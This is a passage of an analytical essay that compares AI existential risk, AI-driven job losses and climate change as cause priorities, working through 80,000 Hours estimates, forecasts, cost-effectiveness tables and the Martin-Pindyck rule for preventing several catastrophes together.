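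The 80,000 Hours ranking does not make unemployment a top priority or show that job losses matter more than climate change, because it is a judgement about different dangers. 80,000 Hours expects the most dramatic effects of AI to come from systems that speed up AI research, and thinks these "could arrive well before mass unemployment becomes a serious risk". Its concern about concentrated power is closer to lasting exclusion, but the main routes it describes are automated armies and surveillance, neither of which depends on job losses. It lists gradual disempowerment separately, as an emerging problem on which the right person might do even more good.

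### The estimate for climate change and its critics

80,000 Hours puts the chance that climate change will directly cause human extinction at less than 1 in 1,000,000. It guesses that the indirect risk, from warming making other dangers worse, is higher, at something like 1 in 10,000. The 2022 version of its article put the direct risk at 1 in 10,000 and the indirect risk at no more than roughly 1 in 1,000.

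Critics of the 2022 version objected that it had derived the indirect figure from the direct one by assuming that the indirect figure was at most ten times as large. Nothing requires the two to be so close. Mass unemployment, for example, has almost no chance of directly killing everyone, but it might still make a nuclear war more likely. The later revision strengthens this objection. It cut the direct estimate by a factor of 100 and the indirect one by a factor of only 10, so the assumed ratio between them, which appears to be a guess in both versions, rose from 10 to 100.

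The critics also questioned 80,000 Hours' advice that people who fear warming will lead to war or a pandemic should work on those dangers directly. They replied that direct work may not be the most effective kind. The safety of advanced AI in 2035 might depend mostly on relations between the great powers at the time, in which case improving those relations could achieve more than another technical paper.

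The best argument for ranking climate change low is that other dangers are risk factors too. Many ordinary failures, such as badly priced water, strain relations between countries, but few people consider them leading causes of nuclear war. A pandemic can also increase tension between countries, and an engineered one could threaten extinction directly. Putting climate change first makes sense only if it worsens other dangers so much more than pandemics or AI do that this outweighs its far smaller direct risk.

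Critics also point out that economic models of climate damage leave out war and mass migration, so the modest losses they project don't show that such events are unlikely. Defenders of the models answer that warming should not set off enormous upheavals if it reduces food and income only slightly. World food prices roughly doubled between 2004 and 2011, which contributed to unrest in several countries but led to no war between great powers. The defenders' reply is reasonable for average losses but weaker for several major harvests failing in the same year, which would be a much larger shock.

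Forecasts do not settle which risk should come first. 80,000 Hours cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where users gave climate change about a 2% chance of reducing the world's population by at least a tenth before 2100, compared with about 11% for nuclear war and 14% for pandemics. The 2% estimate is hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' own view that climate deaths would be extremely unlikely to exceed a billion even in the worst 1% of scenarios. The forecasters may have counted more deaths from wars that warming helped to start.

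### The 2019 case for more attention to climate change

Louis Dixon made a broader case in *Does climate change deserve more attention within EA?*, a 2019 essay for other effective altruists. Dixon argued that asking whether warming could kill everyone overlooks most of the reasons to care about it. Extreme warming is unlikely but poorly understood, and even moderate warming could aggravate conflicts and will hurt poor people who did little to cause it. People therefore have reason to work on it whether they care mainly about global poverty or the long-term future.

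Preventing a climate disaster is good on nearly every moral view, whereas the case for preventing extinction is strongest for people who give great weight to future generations. This breadth is an advantage for anyone unsure which view is right, but it affects only the importance of the problem. It doesn't show that another dollar would achieve much when governments and donors already spend $100 billion a year. The case for more climate spending is therefore strongest for neglected parts of the problem, such as cutting emissions from cement or studying how warming might interact with other catastrophes.

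### A worked comparison

The formula can be applied to AI as a whole, AI-driven economic disruption and climate change, with existential risk as the measure of importance. Most of the inputs are guesses.

| | Existential risk this century | Share removed by doubling spending | Spending per year | Risk removed by another $10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a whole | 10% | 1% | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
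| AI-driven economic disruption | 0.1% | 1% | $100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Climate change | 0.01% | 5% | $100 billion | 1 in 2 billion |

The 10% for AI is Ord's estimate. The current 0.01% figure for climate change and the spending on both risks come from 80,000 Hours. The figure for disruption assumes that disruption accounts for 1% of AI risk. The $100 million is also an assumption, because nobody appears to have counted the spending on preventing economic disruption from becoming an existential catastrophe.

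The figures in the third column are also assumptions. 80,000 Hours considers it plausible that 10,000 people could lower the risk from AI by one percentage point. About 1,000 people work on the problem now, so this estimate implies that each doubling of that number would remove about 3% of a 10% risk. The table uses a more cautious 1% for AI. It uses 5% for climate change because people know more about how to reduce emissions.

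On these figures, an extra dollar spent on AI as a whole does 20,000 times as much good as one spent on climate change, and an extra dollar spent on disruption does 2,000 times as much. Even 80,000 Hours does not believe the real differences are that large, because multiplying the inputs also multiplies their errors.

Economic disruption loses its lead under a few plausible changes to the assumptions. The lead falls to a factor of 200 with the 2022 estimate for climate change, and to 20 if the climate money also goes to a neglected area where it does ten times as much as average. It falls to two if people already spend $1 billion on disruption. If disruption also accounts for 0.1% of AI risk instead of 1%, climate change moves ahead by a factor of five.

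AI as a whole still leads climate change by a factor of 200 after the first two of those changes. But if a reader puts the existential risk from AI at 0.1%, as the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study did, the lead falls to a factor of two, which is close by the organisation's own rule.

### If the aim is to help people now living

Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would measure importance differently. One common unit is the year of healthy life, which combines deaths and lesser harms in a single total.

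| | Expected loss in healthy years | Share prevented by doubling spending | Spending per year | Healthy years saved by another $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a whole | 16 billion | 1% | $1 billion | 160,000 |
| Climate change | 200 million | 5% | $100 billion | 100 |
| AI-driven economic disruption | 13.5 million | 10% | $500 billion | About 3 |

The first row assumes a 10% chance that AI kills all eight billion people, who lose an average of 20 years of life each. The second assumes that warming kills 10 million people now living, who also lose 20 years each, and ignores lost income. The third assumes a 30% chance of a hard transition in which 45 million more people are out of work for five years, and counts each year without a job as the loss of a fifth of a healthy year.

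Spending on economic disruption is much higher here because the aim has changed. Unemployment benefits and retraining do little to prevent an existential catastrophe, but they directly help people who lose their jobs. Rich countries are assumed to spend $500 billion a year on these programmes, a little under 1% of their output. Economic disruption can therefore be neglected as an existential risk even though it already receives a lot of money as a labour problem.

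Climate change now ranks above economic disruption by a factor of about 37. AI as a whole stays first, because a 10% chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 million expected deaths, even if future generations are given no weight. 80,000 Hours also makes this argument, so its ranking of AI does not depend entirely on longtermism.

The case for putting extinction risk ahead of climate change depends on believing that the risk is large and that people can reduce it. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% and doubling the spending removes only a two-thousandth of it, another $1 million saves about 80 healthy years of life, slightly fewer than the same money would save if spent on climate change. Officials can count the tonnes of carbon dioxide a policy avoids, but no one can measure a fall in the probability of extinction. That alone gives a donor who wants evidence that the money worked good reason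 to prefer climate change.

### The argument that mass job loss is likelier

The forum essay *Labor Participation is an Alignment Risk* argues that jobs should come first because sustained mass unemployment is far more likely than a sudden AI catastrophe or extinction. A more likely event can still deserve lower priority if it would do much less harm, so testing the argument requires multiplying each event's probability by its harm and comparing the results.

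| Outcome within 20 years | Probability | Loss if it happens, in healthy years | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained unemployment of 20% | 40% | 1.1 billion | 430 million |
| Sudden AI catastrophe that kills a million people | 4% | 30 million | 1.2 million |
| Human extinction | 0.4% | 240 billion | 960 million |

The probabilities are the midpoints of the author's own ranges. The loss from unemployment assumes that 540 million more people worldwide are out of work for ten years, and each year out of work again counts as a fifth of a healthy year lost. Each death here counts as 30 healthy years lost, because these deaths would come sooner than those in the previous table.

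The argument succeeds against the sudden catastrophe, which has less than a three-hundredth of the expected harm of unemployment, but fails against extinction, even though the table ignores future generations. The unemployment would also have to kill about 44 million people to equal the expected harm of extinction, and the mixed record of past slumps gives no firm basis for assuming deaths on that scale.

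These figures bring disruption roughly level with climate change for people now living. The expected loss of 430 million healthy years is more than twice the 200 million assumed for warming. With the same spending and tractability as before, another $1 million would save about 86 healthy years, against 100 for climate change. The gap of 37 in the previous table came mostly from assuming that a hard transition would be confined to rich countries.

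A government that considers job losses highly likely can test its benefit system on the first people affected and correct mistakes before more people lose their jobs, which it cannot do with extinction. This is a good reason to start preparing early, as the economists' July 2026 statement urges, whichever risk is ranked first.

### The argument that AI will arrive first

Some people would put AI first because of timing. 80,000 Hours reports that the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI has moved from 50 years away to five since 2020. Many of the worst effects of warming would come after 2050. If advanced AI arrives well before then, it may cause a catastrophe that makes the later climate irrelevant, or it may produce cheap ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Either outcome would make efforts to cut emissions today matter less than they seem to.

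*Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks*, a preprint addressed to climate scientists, also starts from the possibility that dangers from AI could arrive sooner than many climate impacts. It describes three broad scenarios for AI and asks how each would affect the value of short-term and long-term research. For example, climate scientists might collaborate with AI safety researchers, or train graduate students differently because AI could automate much of their intellectual work. The preprint advocates no single response and supports continued efforts to address the climate crisis.

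*Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points*, a forum essay, accepts that the timing argument favours AI safety if AGI is dangerous or would make climate change much easier to solve. But AGI might come late and climate disasters early. Governments might also restrict AI, or the technology might prove less revolutionary than people expect.

Emissions also do harm during any delay, and they may push ice sheets past their tipping points. Advanced AI might make it cheaper to remove carbon dioxide from the air. At an assumed $100 a tonne, removing the 320 billion tonnes that UNEP associates with a return to 1.5°C would cost $32 trillion, more than a quarter of a year's world output. Even if AI cut the price by four-fifths, removal would still cost $6.4 trillion.

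The timing argument is weaker than it looks, even for people who accept its forecasts. Suppose there is a 60% chance that advanced AI will make today's emissions cuts worthless, by solving the problem or by causing a catastrophe. The cuts keep their full value in the other 40% of cases, so their expected value falls by a factor of 2.5. That change is far too small to decide a comparison in which other inputs vary by factors of 10 or 100.

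Timing may matter more for choices within climate work. Someone who expects AI to transform the world by 2045 has reason to favour protection against heatwaves and failed harvests in the next 20 years over projects that would help in 2090. The same reasoning applies to job losses, because a benefit system that takes 15 years to build might be ready too late.

### Why several catastrophes cannot be ranked one at a time

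All the comparisons so far treat each danger separately. "Averting Catastrophes", a 2015 paper by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck in the *American Economic Review*, shows that this can give the wrong answer when the dangers are large and expensive to prevent. Paying to prevent one disaster leaves people with less money to prevent the next, and the benefit of preventing one depends on which others remain.

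They describe each catastrophe with two numbers. Let *w* be the largest share of their consumption that people would permanently give up to prevent it, and *t* the share that prevention would actually cost. Judged alone, a project is worth doing if *w* is greater than *t*. For several projects together, and with a standard assumption about how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, their rule is to choose the set with the highest value of:

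*[1 + the sum of w ÷ (1 − w) for each project] × [the product of (1 − t) for each project]*

The benefits of preventing several catastrophes add, while the costs multiply. Suppose people would give up 40% of their consumption to prevent a large catastrophe and 10% to prevent a smaller one, and that prevention costs 30% and 7% of consumption respectively. Doing nothing has a score of 1.

| Catastrophes prevented | Calculation | Score |
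|---|---|---|
| Large one only | 1.667 × 0.70 | 1.167 |
| Small one only | 1.111 × 0.93 | 1.033 |
| Both | 1.778 × 0.70 × 0.93 | 1.157 |

Preventing either catastrophe is worthwhile on its own, but the best choice is to prevent only the larger one. People who have already given up 30% of their consumption to do that can less easily afford to give up another 7% to prevent the smaller one. Choosing projects in order of their benefit-cost ratios would instead lead to preventing both, starting with the smaller catastrophe, which has a ratio of 1.43 against 1.33 for the larger.

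This result matters less for the spending that effective altruists argue about. The $1 billion a year spent on controlling AI is less than a thousandth of 1% of world output, so it makes nobody noticeably poorer, and a donor can judge small projects separately. Climate finance, at $1.6 trillion, is about 1.3% of world output. Martin and Pindyck's warning applies most to governments, which would need to choose a whole package if they were considering several very costly policies at once, such as rapid decarbonisation, permanent incomes for displaced workers and a slowdown of AI that gives up years of economic growth.

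### Work that helps with both problems

Some policies would help protect people from both AI-driven disruption and climate change. Unemployment insurance pays a coal miner whose pit has closed as well as an accountant replaced by an AI system. A benefit that rises automatically with local unemployment can reach people after a flood or a wave of layoffs without new legislation. It may also prevent some of the unrest that Ponticelli and Voth linked to spending cuts.

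Stronger public institutions would help in a similar way. A statistical agency that tracks jobs and prices every month can detect a labour-market shock or a food shortage early. Grain reserves, and power grids that keep working when one part fails, would be useful after an extreme drought or an AI-driven cyberattack. Liu and colleagues' emphasis on vulnerability supports such measures, because they do not require predicting which shock will come first.

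A policy that addresses two problems can do less good than one that addresses a single problem well. Suppose a general programme does 60% as much for each problem as a specialised programme would. The general programme is better only if a dollar of specialised spending on the second problem does more than two-thirds as much good as a dollar of specialised spending on the first. General programmes make most sense for people who think spending on either problem does about as much good, or who have no confidence in any ranking of the two.

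80,000 Hours suggests that a community should spread its people across several problems and consider what each person does best, because the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the typical one. By this reasoning, an expert on unemployment insurance might do more good by preparing for job losses than by retraining as an AI safety researcher, even if AI safety ranks higher.

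The two problems also affect each other. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and it expected their annual emissions to reach about 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2035. At the usual rate of 0.1°C of warming per 200 billion tonnes, 25 years of emissions at that level would add less than 0.004°C. The agency also thought that wide use of existing AI to save energy could cut emissions by several times what data centres produce, though companies may not use it that way.

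Indirect effects could be larger and are harder to estimate. Two researchers at the University of Oxford's Environmental Change Institute argue that AI affects the climate through changes in people's behaviour as well as through data centres. An analysis described in Tech Policy Press maps dozens of possible links between AI's social, economic and other harms and the policies and technologies needed for net-zero emissions. For example, misinformation could weaken support for climate laws, and voters who had lost their jobs might refuse to pay more for energy. The analysis treats these links as still emerging and does not establish how strong they are.

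Economic growth could have the largest effect. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18% a year. Even if emissions per dollar of output fell by 10% every year, much faster than they have been falling, total emissions would still rise by about 6% a year and double in 12 years. A world depression would cut emissions too little to matter much. If carbon dioxide emissions fell by 15% and recovered steadily over a decade, the world would emit about 30 billion tonnes less and be about 0.015°C cooler.
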